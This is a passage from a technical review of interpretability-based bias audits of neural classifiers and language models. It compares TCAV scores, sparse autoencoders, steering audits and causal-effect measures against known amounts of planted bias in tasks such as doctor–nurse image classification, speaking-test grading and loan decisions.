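|---|---|---|---|---|
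| English at A2 or above | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Female | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Aged 30 or under | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Dutch speaker | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Gujarati speaker | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Gender and first language are easy to read at the Whisper grader's input, but the predicted score barely responds to them. The researchers did not report the influence of the other six first languages, because those were not readable in both BERT layers. The finding that Whisper encodes first language without using it is therefore based only on Dutch and Gujarati.

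The inner layer of the Whisper grader is a partial exception. Its value for Dutch speakers, 0.89, is the same as its value for English at A2 or above. Either the grader responds to the Dutch vector about as much as to English ability, or the measure is too weak at this layer to distinguish them.

In the BERT grader, the value for Dutch speakers falls from 0.91 to 0.52 with depth, possibly because the vector is entangled with English ability. The value for Gujarati speakers, whom examiners scored lower than average, rises slightly. The value for women in the second layer is 1.11 with no matching score gap, but that vector was only 51.8% accurate, so it may not represent gender at all.

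The number of activations could also explain much of the apparent trend. Two random directions among *n* activations typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√*n*, which is ±0.04 in the first BERT layer and ±0.22 in the second. The Dutch vector's similarity to the gradient is 0.09 in the first layer and 0.48 in the second, about 2.2 times the typical random size in both. Real gradients and concept vectors don't point in random directions, so this is only a rough guide, but it means 0.91 and 0.52 are not directly comparable. Recomputing the measure with shuffled labels at each layer would give a better baseline.

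The researchers repeated the test on a second collection of learners' speech. In the BERT grader, the value for English at B1 or higher (B1 is one level above A2) fell from 0.77 to 0.23 between the shallower and deeper layers, again indicating a stronger response. Gender was readable only in the Whisper grader, with values of 1.02 and 0.99.

### Making the groups easier to read

Labroo and colleagues tried to reduce entanglement between concepts with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. For the 20-activation BERT layer, the list had 80 numbers, at most 16 of them nonzero. The researchers computed concept vectors from these lists and converted the vectors back into directions in the original layer.

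The groups became easier to read, and no vector still assigned nearly everyone to one group. But most measurements of influence moved closer to 1. In the second BERT layer, the value for Dutch speakers rose from 0.52 to 0.92, so an auditor who used only the autoencoder would have missed most of the response.

The researchers explain that the autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, not to preserve the directions that affect the score. They found the loss greatest in the layer with 20 activations and smallest in the one with 2,048, where the value for Dutch speakers stayed at 0.96. But in that same layer, the value for English at A2 or above went from 0.83 to 0.95, a change that also removes most of the response. They suggest training future autoencoders to preserve the grader's score as well.

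### Locating bias in a census classifier

In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) look for the layer most involved in bias without using concept vectors. Their tool runs inside a code editor and trains its own network on a table of data. They tested it by predicting from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The network has five hidden layers, with 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons.

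The tool first looks for people whose predictions seem to depend on age, race, sex or native country. It then measures how strongly each layer's activations respond to changes in those people's data. The second layer had the highest value, 1.933. An earlier tool, DICE, had also identified the second layer on the same data. Within that layer, the tool switches individual neurons on or off to find the ones that most affect its measure of discrimination.

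The choice of people is questionable, however. For each person, the tool averages the predicted probabilities over different values of the protected attributes and measures how uncertain the average is. A prediction of 50% that stayed the same for every sex, race, age and country would get the maximum score for discrimination. The tool flags anyone whose average prediction is less than about 98.7% certain, and it flagged 96% of the people tested.

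The layer measurement also covers changes to inputs other than the protected attributes, so the second layer may be the most sensitive to input changes in general. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari caution that because the tool trains its own network, its results may not match those for the classifier a developer uses.

### Choosing and reporting layers

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that auditors usually choose a deep layer, often the second-to-last, but that the right choice depends on the concept and the network. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. They focused on layers near the output, leaving out the last block for ImageNet, and used only concept vectors with at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples.

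Requiring a minimum accuracy is sensible, but the layer where a concept is most readable isn't necessarily the most informative about its influence, as with gender at the Whisper grader's input. For a doctor–nurse classifier, an auditor could choose one middle layer and two or three later ones before computing any scores. The report should then give each layer's held-out accuracy, TCAV score, random baseline and effect size, including for layers that showed no effect. An average over layers is a poor substitute because positive and negative responses can cancel out.

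If the layers disagree, the auditor should first repeat the measurement with new examples. If the disagreement disappears, it was probably noise. A disagreement that involves only tiny effects may not matter. The auditor should also check whether the layers' concept vectors differ in accuracy or in how entangled they are with other concepts.

The classifier may still use the group even if the layers continue to disagree. If a small move along an early "male" vector changes the doctor logit, the change must pass through the later layers, so a later "male" vector that shows no effect has missed the direction that carries it. If only the later vector has an effect, the network may combine several cues into a representation of gender that the early vector doesn't capture. In either case, the auditor can report that the output responds to a gender vector at a particular layer. If the layers give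 opposite signs, the auditor can't tell from these scores alone whether being male raises or lowers the doctor logit. Nicolson and colleagues took the same position on the ruler.

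## How well the scores track a known amount of bias

Even a score that agrees across layers is hard to check, because nobody knows how much a real classifier depends on gender. Researchers can instead train a classifier on data in which they have set how strongly gender, or some other cue, correlates with the label, and then compare the scores with that correlation. This test can show whether the scores reveal that the classifier depends on a cue, whether they identify the right cue among several, and whether they reflect the strength of the dependence. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

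### Photographs with captions

Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they introduced TCAV. They added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different amount of caption noise. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of having a random word instead, such as "rabbit". A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

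The researchers could not control whether a network learned to use the picture or the caption, so they estimated this afterwards from its accuracy on photographs without captions. A network that relied on captions should do badly on these. The researchers then computed one concept vector for each class's pictures and another for its captions, shuffling the pixels outside the caption in the caption examples.

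For cabs, the networks did well without captions, and the picture concept scored higher than the caption concept at every noise level. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions improved as the noise increased, and so did the TCAV score for the picture concept. This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two cues as different as a photograph and a line of text, but men and women in hospital photographs differ in much subtler ways.

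The evidence that the scores track the amount of bias is weaker. Kim and colleagues compare the two trends across only four networks and give no statistic for how closely they agree. Accuracy without captions is also an imperfect measure of how much a network relies on them, because a network might recognise a cab without a caption and still follow the caption when there is one. Showing the networks cabs captioned "cucumber" would have tested this directly.

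Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the networks from saliency maps, which score each pixel by its effect on the output. Each person saw maps for one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise, and rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales. Their answers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The participants never saw TCAV scores, so the study does not show that people would have understood those better.

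### Five doctor–nurse classifiers

Tong and Kagal tested TCAV on a demographic bias, using their five doctor–nurse classifiers. They measured each classifier's disparity as the accuracy gap between men and women, averaged over the two occupations. In the version trained only on male doctors and female nurses, the gap was 18.2 percentage points for doctors and 20.5 for nurses, which gives a disparity of 19.4.

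Their TCAV measure is the difference between the scores for "men" and "women", again averaged over the two occupations. They froze the network's convolutional layers during training, so all five classifiers share the same concept vectors, and any difference in scores comes from the later layers. The first column below gives the share of men among doctors in the training data, which is also the share of women among nurses.

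| Men among doctors | Accuracy disparity | "Doctor" scores: men, women | "Nurse" scores: men, women | TCAV measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 100, 54 | 98, 56 | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 96, 57 | 93, 57 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 89, 82 | 90, 84 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 58, 91 | 60, 92 | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 62, 94 | 61, 98 | 34.5 |

The TCAV measure clearly separates the balanced classifier from the other four. The "doctor" scores also change in the expected direction, with "men" scoring higher than "women" when most doctors in the training data were men and lower when most were women.

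The size of the TCAV measure doesn't track the size of the disparity, though. Going from 75% to 100% male doctors multiplied the disparity by five but raised the TCAV measure by only about a sixth. The classifier with the largest disparity, 25.9, has a lower TCAV measure than the one with a disparity of 3.7. Among the four skewed classifiers, the rank correlation between disparity and TCAV measure is zero.

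The disparity of 2.0 for the balanced classifier also seems to be a mistake, since the accuracies Tong and Kagal report for it give 4.0. If so, the balanced classifier has a slightly larger disparity than the 75% version, although its TCAV measure is far smaller.

Part of the mismatch may come from using the accuracy gap as the reference, because an accuracy gap is not the same as dependence on gender. The TCAV measure tracks the skew of the training data more closely. It rises from 6.5 to 37.5 to 44.0 as the share of male doctors grows, and from 6.5 to 32.5 to 34.5 as that share shrinks.

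The other part arises because the score counts the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their size. If moving towards "men" adds 0.1 to every doctor logit in one classifier and 2 in another, and leaves the nurse logits alone, both classifiers score 100 for "men", but in the second the move can overturn a much larger lead for "nurse". Tong and Kagal similarly explain that an image with a positive sensitivity did not necessarily get its label because of the concept.

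The nurse scores also raise doubts about the direction. In the classifier trained only on male doctors and female nurses, "men" should count towards "doctor" and against "nurse", but it scores 100 for one and 98 for the other. Moving towards "men" raises both logits in nearly every picture, and the scores do not show which rises faster. The TCAV measure hides this problem because it does not account for which gender scored higher.

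Tong and Kagal write that they used the opposite gender as the comparison set, which should make the "men" and "women" vectors nearly opposite and each pair of scores add up to about 100. The pairs add up to between 149 and 174, so the two vectors may have something in common, such as "person".

The concept sets also took a lot of work. Tong and Kagal first tried Labeled Faces in the Wild, which Kim and colleagues had suggested for fairness analysis, but it worked poorly because it contains head portraits and the classifiers' photographs show whole bodies. They then collected 100 images per gender from a search engine, covering many occupations so that they could reuse the sets. In a second task, which was to distinguish basketball players from volleyball players, the shortage of non-white people in the search-engine images raised the gender scores for volleyball but not for basketball, so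 the vectors were measuring race and gender together.

Tong and Kagal conclude that TCAV has no significant advantage over a direct audit, in which someone labels test images by gender and compares error rates. If each task needs its own concept sets, building them takes about as much effort as labelling a test set, and a labelled test set measures the disparity directly. One of their heat-map measures followed the disparity fairly well, with values of 59.6, 15.7, 10.8, 17.6 and 39.3 in the order of the table. But computing it requires most of the work of a direct audit, because it compares how often the classifier was wrong about men and about women when its heat map highlighted a feature such as the face or hair.

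### A planted bias in a speaking test

In *Analysing Bias in Spoken Language Assessment Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Wei, Gales and Knill (2021) tested whether concept vectors could detect a bias, which is easier than measuring its size. They used the same business English test that Labroo and colleagues later studied, but with an older kind of grader that scores speech from hand-designed features. They added a bias related to first language to one version of the grader, and the concept vectors detected it. A strong bias that the method found using only the training data also appeared in held-out tests marked by experts.

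The method was intended for screening. A speaking test can be biased by first language, age, recording conditions or the habits of particular examiners, and having experts mark enough speech to check for all of these would be impractical. Concept vectors can identify the most likely problems, and the testing organisation can then collect expert-marked speech for those. This works even if the bias scores are only roughly right, as long as serious problems stand out.

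### Identifying the right concept

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test of TCAV in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 classifiers, four for each of four visual features of a mole, such as its pigmentation, and checked whether several audit methods could identify which feature each one had been trained to detect. They paired training images that differed strongly in the target feature but were closely matched on six others.

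TCAV passed if, in at least six of eight settings, the target feature scored highest of the seven and its score differed significantly from those of random vectors. It passed for 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 classifiers but none of the four vision transformers. A causal test, which generates altered images and observes the classifier's output, passed for all 16 classifiers.

Captum's version of TCAV, with its default settings, failed for all three classifiers tested. Almost 96% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1. Such scores are expected in the last layers of a convolutional network, and they leave little room to rank seven features.

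Rahman and colleagues also trained a classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. It had nothing real to learn, so they required its largest effect to be less than 25% of the typical largest effect in the real melanoma classifiers. With TCAV, its largest effect was 83% of that typical value. This is only one classifier, but the result suggests that TCAV can give an extreme score to a network that has learned nothing relevant. TCAV also ranked the seven features differently after retraining, with an average rank correlation of only 0.32 between classifiers that had the same architecture but different random seeds.

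An earlier attempt in the same study shows how a known-answer test can go wrong. The researchers had built a classifier for "blue-whitish veil" by contrasting images with high and low values of that feature. Almost no images had much of it, and the two groups differed far more in their blood vessels than in the veil. TCAV still passed the test because its concept set came from the same labels and had the same flaw. The same mistake in a gender audit would be to plant a bias using photographs of men in offices and then build the "men" concept set from the same collection. TCAV could then pass by responding to the office backgrounds, even if it did not detect gender.

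### Planted demographic bias at several strengths

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, varied the strength of a demographic bias. In one task, networks had to tell blond from non-blond hair. In the most skewed training set, all but 50 of the 10,000 photographs showed either blond women or non-blond men. They then raised the share of exceptions to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They also introduced similar links between sex and disease in chest X-rays and brain scans.

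The most skewed ResNet-50 hair classifier was right only about 21% of the time on its worst combination of hair and gender. Yet a linear classifier could predict gender from its second-to-last layer about as well as from the balanced version's, with AUCs of 0.982 and 0.972. An auditor who used these AUCs to estimate bias would have seen hardly any difference between the two hair classifiers.

Achara and colleagues' own measure uses heat maps instead of concept vectors. It ranks image regions by their importance to three networks: the audited one, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict gender. It then correlates the audited network's ranking with the gender network's, after removing what the balanced network explains. For the ResNet-50 hair classifier, the correlation was 0.96 at the strongest skew and fell as the researchers added exceptions.

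This is better evidence of tracking than there is for TCAV, but the same value can correspond to different amounts of bias in different tasks. As the skew weakened, the correlation became negative for hair but moved towards zero for X-rays. The method also needs a balanced reference network, which an outside auditor could train only with access to suitable data labelled by gender.

Synthetic data allow even finer control over the amount of bias. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses synthetic tabular data and raises the correlation between one input and the protected attribute from 0 to 1. In a comparison version, the groups' inputs still differ, but the correct answer no longer depends on the protected attribute. An audit method that flags bias in this version is detecting a difference in the input data rather than in the predictions.

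*Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* does something similar with simulated brain scans, producing versions of the same simulated person with and without a feature that marks a group. These pairs would suit the test that Pahde and colleagues used to find a concept's true direction. But the simulated groups do not represent any real population, so a method that works on them might still fail on gender or race.

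*E-TCAV* (2026) relies on correlations already present in photographs of celebrities rather than planted ones. For example, a hair-colour network may learn to treat neckties as a clue, in which case "necktie" should score low for "blonde". This is a weaker standard because it assumes the network learned the correlation, and an audit is meant to find out whether it did.

### When contributions cancel out

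Tong and Kagal judged TCAV against a gap in the classifier's results, but a small gap can hide large differences in how the classifier reaches them. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, prove this for networks whose last step is a weighted sum:

logit = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Each activation *a* contributes its value times its weight *w* to the logit. Among people with the same correct label, such as real doctors, the researchers compare each activation's average contribution for one group with its average for everyone. The signed differences add up to exactly the group's gap in average logit, while their absolute values add up to the attribution gap, which can be much larger.

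Suppose the last layer has one activation for hair and one for clothing. Among real doctors, hair contributes 0.8 less to the doctor logit for women than for doctors overall, and clothing contributes 0.7 more. The output gap is only 0.1, while the attribution gap is 1.5. Özbulak and colleagues define the cancellation ratio as

1 − (output gap / attribution gap) = 1 − 0.1/1.5 ≈ 0.93

so about 93% of the attribution gap disappears in the sum. At a hospital where male and female doctors dress alike, the clothing difference would vanish and the women's average logit would be 0.8 too low.

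The researchers trained 960 networks to detect either skin cancer or glaucoma, an eye disease, and looked at differences by gender for skin cancer and by race for glaucoma. In the networks they selected for comparison, the cancellation ratio was between 0.63 and 0.83 when training penalised only unequal outputs, and between 0.29 and 0.46 when it also penalised the attribution gap. The added penalty also reduced the differences in error rates by 9% to 39% and changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. They chose these networks by their results on the test data, so the improvement may be smaller on new data.

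The cancellation ratio depends on how the network divides up the evidence. Rotating the last layer's activations so that a single activation carried the whole logit, and adjusting the weights to match, would leave every prediction the same but reduce the ratio to zero. A high ratio is therefore easiest to interpret when the pieces have a meaning, like hair and clothing in the example, but the activations of a real network usually don't have one.

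Concept vectors can miss cancelling contributions too. If the last step is a weighted sum and the auditor uses the difference of means as the concept vector, the sensitivity to "male" is proportional to the difference in average logit between the photographs of men and of women. When the effects of hair and clothing cancel out in those photographs, the sensitivity is close to zero. Separate vectors for hair and clothing could reveal both effects, if the auditor thought to test them.

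### Detecting, ranking and measuring

To detect bias with TCAV scores, an auditor needs to know what scores occur without it. Someone who can retrain the doctor–nurse classifier could train a balanced version and several versions with shuffled labels, and treat a score as a warning only if it differs clearly from theirs. Using a cut-off from another task is risky. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) scores concepts that a program finds automatically, and in bird photographs those above 0.55 reliably reflected the background, which was the planted bias. For networks trained on coloured digits without a planted bias, the reported maximum was 0.7, so the cut-off from the bird photographs might have produced false alarms there.

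Ranking concepts within one classifier is reasonable if their vectors come from the same layer and the same method, their example sets are comparable, and the scores are not all close to 0 or 1. The auditor should also check that the order stays the same with new examples and, where possible, after retraining. Ranking different classifiers by how biased they are is harder. Tong and Kagal's five classifiers shared an architecture and a set of concept vectors, but the TCAV measure still ranked the skewed ones incorrectly by disparity.

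Measuring bias with these scores requires a calibration curve, made by training versions of the classifier with known amounts of bias and recording the score for each. Tong and Kagal's results give a rough curve with five points, but it is too flat to be useful. At three of the points, TCAV scores of 32.5, 34.5 and 37.5 corresponded to accuracy gaps of 9.2, 25.9 and 3.7 percentage points. An auditor who got a score of 35 for a similar classifier could not tell whether the gap was 4 points or 26 without comparing error rates on labelled photographs.

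## Whether the group attribute causes the prediction

To call a classifier biased is to claim that a person would have got a different result as a member of another group. Accuracy gaps and concept scores can disagree partly because neither directly measures this causal effect. An auditor can test for it by changing the group in the input, or try to approximate that test by changing the activations inside the network.

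### A slope, a changed activation and a changed person

Suppose the doctor–nurse classifier labels a female doctor "nurse" because the nurse logit is 2.0 higher than the doctor logit. The auditor finds that each unit of movement along the "male" vector reduces this gap by 0.5. A conceptual sensitivity measures only this rate of change.

The auditor would have to move the activations by more than four units to change the decision, assuming the slope stays the same. Suppose photographs of men and women are only 1.5 units apart on average. A move of that size reduces the lead to 1.25, so the classifier still labels the woman a "nurse". A move of five units would change the label to "doctor", but it would put her activations further out than those of almost any real man.

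Replacing the woman with a man in the same coat and corridor is another test. It changes the activations in many directions, some of which may affect the logits without being part of the "male" vector, so the decision might change even though the 1.5-unit move did not change it. If the vector also encodes offices, moving along it can change the decision when the replacement does not, because the move changes the apparent setting as well as the apparent gender.

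### Comparing concept scores with known effects

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned the changed-person test into a definition. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, is one of the authors. For a concept that is either present or absent,

causal concept effect = average output with the concept set to present − average output with it set to absent

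The word "set" in the definition means that the images in each pair must differ only in the concept. Comparing existing photographs of male and female doctors would mix the effect of gender with the effects of everything else that differs between the photographs. The ideal comparison would replace each man with a woman dressed and positioned in the same way.

Nobody can change only the group attribute in a photograph of a person, so Goyal and colleagues started with the task of telling horizontal bars from vertical ones, which Schrouff and colleagues later used too. They varied how often each kind of bar was red in the training data and measured the true effect of colour by recolouring each test image.

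| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The numbers in the two columns need not match, because one is a change in probability and the other a share of images. The TCAV scores do rank these four classifiers in the right order. But in another experiment, where 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, the classifier learned to ignore colour and still had a TCAV score of 1.0, the same as the classifier that used colour most.

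The researchers found much the same with photographs of faces. They trained classifiers to tell women from men and used an image generator to change people's hair colour. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men in the training data were blonde, changing hair colour altered the output by only about 0.05, but blonde hair had a TCAV score of 0.755.

Goyal and colleagues propose training an image generator to produce the pairs. One version generates both images from scratch, and the other alters a real photograph. For the most skewed bars, the true effect was 0.58. The first version estimated 0.59, and the second estimated 0.30. This underestimate is a practical problem because audits are about real cases, so an auditor would usually prefer to alter real photographs. The generator can also learn the same correlations as the classifier. If bicycles usually appear with cars in its training data,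 it may add a car whenever the auditor asks for a bicycle. The researchers suggest checking that a concept that must matter has a large effect and that a meaningless one has almost none.

Such pairs are easier to create for text, because people can write them. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid workers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only one aspect changed (food, service, ambiance or noise), which produced 15,089 texts including the originals. The researchers trained language models to predict the star rating, then compared how much each edit actually changed the output with the change that various explanation methods predicted. In one of the larger effects, changing the food from bad to good raised the rating predicted by one model, BERT, by 1.9 stars on average.

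TCAV did no better than random guessing at predicting the direction of the change. The researchers measured this with a distance that is 0 for the right direction and 1 for no relation. TCAV averaged between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models, whether they predicted two, three or five rating levels. A much simpler method looked up a different real review with the desired combination of aspects and used the difference in output. It scored about 0.6 with five levels.

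The comparison was somewhat unfair to TCAV, which receives no information about whether the editor made the food better or worse. An auditor normally knows which way the group changes. The concepts were also opinions about restaurants rather than demographic groups. Still, the simple method's success suggests that an auditor with enough labelled cases should try matching real people before computing any vectors.

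### How a steering audit works

Cyberey and colleagues turned steering into a full audit that moves the activations over a range and records what happens to the decision. The example below is a language model that reads loan applications and predicts whether each applicant is a "good" or "bad" credit risk.

The auditor first writes down a requirement, in this case that gender should not affect the prediction. The auditor then turns the bank's records into text, listing the applicant's gender as "unknown".

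The auditor then computes a gender vector from separate sentences unrelated to loans, using a variation on the difference of means. Each sentence gets a score from −1 to 1, the difference between the probabilities the model gives to the two genders. Sentences that the model associates strongly with one gender get more weight, and the average activations for neutral sentences serve as the zero point. The auditor uses a second batch of sentences to choose the layer.

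The same batch also sets the length of the vector. Suppose strongly feminine sentences lie at 6 along the direction and have scores of 0.8, while strongly masculine ones lie at −6 and have scores of −0.8. The positions differ by 12 and the scores by 1.6, so one unit of steering is 12/1.6 = 7.5. This ties the size of the intervention to the model's range, although a full unit goes slightly past the strongly gendered sentences.

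Before steering, the auditor removes whatever gender signal the application already carries. If an application lies at 2 along the gender direction, the auditor subtracts 2. This puts all applications at the same neutral point. The full intervention is

new activations = old activations − (existing signal × direction) + (λ × vector)

where λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. For each of the 11 values, the rest of the network computes the probability of "bad".

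Finally, the auditor fits a straight line to these probabilities and takes its slope as the sensitivity score. The model meets the requirement if the score's absolute value is no greater than a threshold the auditor has chosen. The slope is meant to estimate the same rate of change as a conceptual sensitivity, but it covers a wide range of activations and keeps the size of the effect. Because of the reset, it describes a neutralised version of each applicant, which may behave differently from the original if the network's responses are curved.

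### Four simulated decisions

Cyberey and colleagues tried the audit on four tasks:

| Task | What the model reads | Decision | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | One sentence spoken by the defendant | Convict or acquit; life or death sentence | Race |
| Credit | 1,000 profiles from a German credit dataset | Good or bad risk | Gender |
| Admissions | Grades, clubs, recommendation letters and first name | Admit or not | Gender, race |
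| Medicine | Exam questions about a patient | One of four answers | Gender, race |

For comparison, they also ran a conventional audit, in which they changed the stated gender or race, the first name, or the defendant's dialect and compared the outputs. In admissions and medicine, most models showed differences of less than one percentage point in this audit, and the steering scores were similarly low. This is a useful check that steering does not produce evidence of bias everywhere.

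In the other two tasks, the steering score was much larger than the effect of changing the attribute in the input. Changing the stated gender in the credit profiles changed Llama-3.1-8B's rate of "bad" predictions by only 0.7 percentage points, while the steering score was 5.1 points, with men more likely to be predicted "bad". In the trial task, Saul-7B's steering score was 19.7 points, compared with a 2.9-point effect from changing the dialect.

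These pairs of numbers are not quite comparable. The conventional figure is the difference between two groups, but the steering score is the change for one unit of λ, and the masculine and feminine ends are two units apart. On the fitted line, Llama's rate differs by about 10 points between the ends, twice its steering score. The fairer figure to compare could be 5, 10 or something much smaller, depending on how far apart real male and female applicants lie along the vector.

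### Did steering reveal a hidden bias?

Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering detects a real dependence that the conventional audit misses. Their best evidence comes from replacing the stated gender in the credit profiles with first names from the baby-name records. If the models respond to gender, more strongly gendered names should produce a larger gap. The table shows this gap as the rate of "bad" predictions for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points, next to the steering score.

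| Model | Stated gender | Names at least 90% one sex | Names almost exclusive to one sex | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.03 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For three of the models, the gap grows towards the steering score as the names become more gendered. The gap for Fin-Llama3, a financial model, even changes sign to match that of the steering score. Because the names appear in the input, this is evidence about how the models respond to text they could receive in practice. Steering revealed little more about Qwen2.5-7B, because stating the gender already produced about as large a gap.

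In Llama, the gap more than triples between names that are at least 90% one sex and names that are almost exclusive to one. Such a sudden jump is odd, because a name that is 95% female is hardly ambiguous. The most exclusive names may differ in other ways, such as how rare they are or which ethnic groups use them. A better check would match male and female names on these characteristics. It would also divide each gap by the distance between the names along the gender vector, so that the name test and the steering test are in the same units.

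The researchers also tested whether steering changed how much the other variables in the application affect the predictions. For each variable, such as credit history, they calculated the share of the variation in predictions that it accounts for on its own. In the credit task, steering changed the shares of the five most influential variables by at most 0.01, while stating the gender changed them by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07. Steering caused a larger change in the admissions task, where one of the race vectors lowered the share for grades in Ministral-8B from 0.63 to 0.58.

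Stable shares show that steering did not scramble the application, but not that the vector contains only gender. If the vector also carried "gentle" or "responsible", from the stereotyped sentences used to build it, steering might lower every applicant's predicted risk by the same amount without changing any of the shares.

The trial results are much harder to reconcile with a hidden bias. The table compares the earlier steering scores from the dialect vector with the effects of changing the input. The numbers are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more convictions for black defendants.

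| Model | Changing the dialect | Stating the race | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 |

In all four models, steering raises convictions and stating the race lowers them. Cyberey and colleagues treat the conflict between the results for dialect and for stated race as a sign that conventional audits are unreliable, and note that their own two race vectors at least shift convictions in the same direction. But the two vectors can do this because both encode the same second concept besides race. If a court file gives the defendant's race, the effect of stating it is the one that matters for that defendant, however consistent the vectors' effects are.

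Both effects could be real. Developers train language models to avoid open discrimination, so a model may overcorrect when the word "black" appears in its input while still associating some features of black speech with guilt. Steering would then capture the association, while stating the race would trigger the overcorrection. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The size of the steering effect is also uncertain, since the second race vector gave Saul-7B a score of 4.62 instead of 19.66.

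Steering can also be the less sensitive method. In the admissions task, adding the applicant's race to the profile changed Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate by 3.18 points in favour of black applicants. The two steering vectors changed it by 0.88 and 0.14 points, so an auditor who relied on steering would have missed most of the effect.

The credit results are therefore reasonable evidence that some of these models respond to gendered names more than a simple test suggests. The 20-point conviction result is not good evidence that Saul-7B treats black defendants that much worse. All the models are small (seven or eight billion parameters) and date from 2024, so neither result is much evidence about the far more capable models available in late 2026.

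### Moving the activations too far

A mortgage study shows more clearly that steering a model and changing its inputs can give different results. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a typically black or typically white name. The names made no difference to approvals or to the model's confidence. The researchers then averaged the difference in activations across the pairs and added multiples of this average to the model's activations as it processed individual applications. At some layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions.

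In Gemma-3, steering applications with white names towards "black" changed many more decisions than steering applications with black names towards "white". Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the models have a latent bias that checks on outputs cannot detect.

However, the steps were very large. Swapping the name moves the activations by one average difference, by definition, while the researchers tried steps of 5 to 40 average differences. The study therefore shows that moving the activations can change the decision. It also shows that changing the name does not change the decision, which is the relevant finding for an applicant today.

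Latent bias could still matter if something else activated it. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and it found wordings that produced a significant bias against applicants with black names without openly asking for one. They also created a consistent bias by training fewer than 6,000 added parameters in one layer. These results are good reasons to worry about tampering, but they don't show that the model discriminates as deployed.

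Steps as large as those in the mortgage study may also produce activations that no real input would, a concern raised earlier. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active and affect the output when a researcher intervenes. The intervention then reveals behavior that the network is capable of but doesn't show on natural inputs.

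The direction can cause the same problem even with a moderate step, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explained. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the network's output equals the second. Only the first differs between men and women. A woman's photograph gives (0, 1) and a man's gives (4, 1), so the output is 1 for both and gender has no effect on it.

Now suppose the auditor uses a direction that points equally along both activations, (0.71, 0.71), and moves the woman's activations to the man's position along it. The man's activations differ from the woman's by (4, 0), and the component of that difference along this direction is (2, 2). The woman's activations become (2, 3) and the output rises from 1 to 3. Copying all of the man's activations would have left the output at 1.

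Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a general version of this. If the activations are split into perpendicular parts, then for small changes the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying everything. In the example, the part along (0.71, 0.71) adds 2 to the output, and the remaining part, (2, −2), subtracts 2. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining part has an opposite effect. On one benchmark, directions that researchers had trained to change the output scored two to three times as high as copying everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to training that rewards larger effects, so a larger effect is not stronger evidence that the network uses the concept.

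In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models to test whether an intervention can succeed through the wrong mechanism. The pathways had no effect on the ordinary test prompts. On a gender task with one type of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions with trained directions worked mainly through the planted pathways.

A vector made by subtracting averages is safer in this respect. In the two-activation example it would be (1, 0), and moving along it would correctly have no effect. Cyberey and colleagues' vectors are broadly of this kind, because the method for constructing them doesn't reward a larger effect on the loan or trial decision. They still need sensible step sizes, and a few controls would make the results easier to trust.

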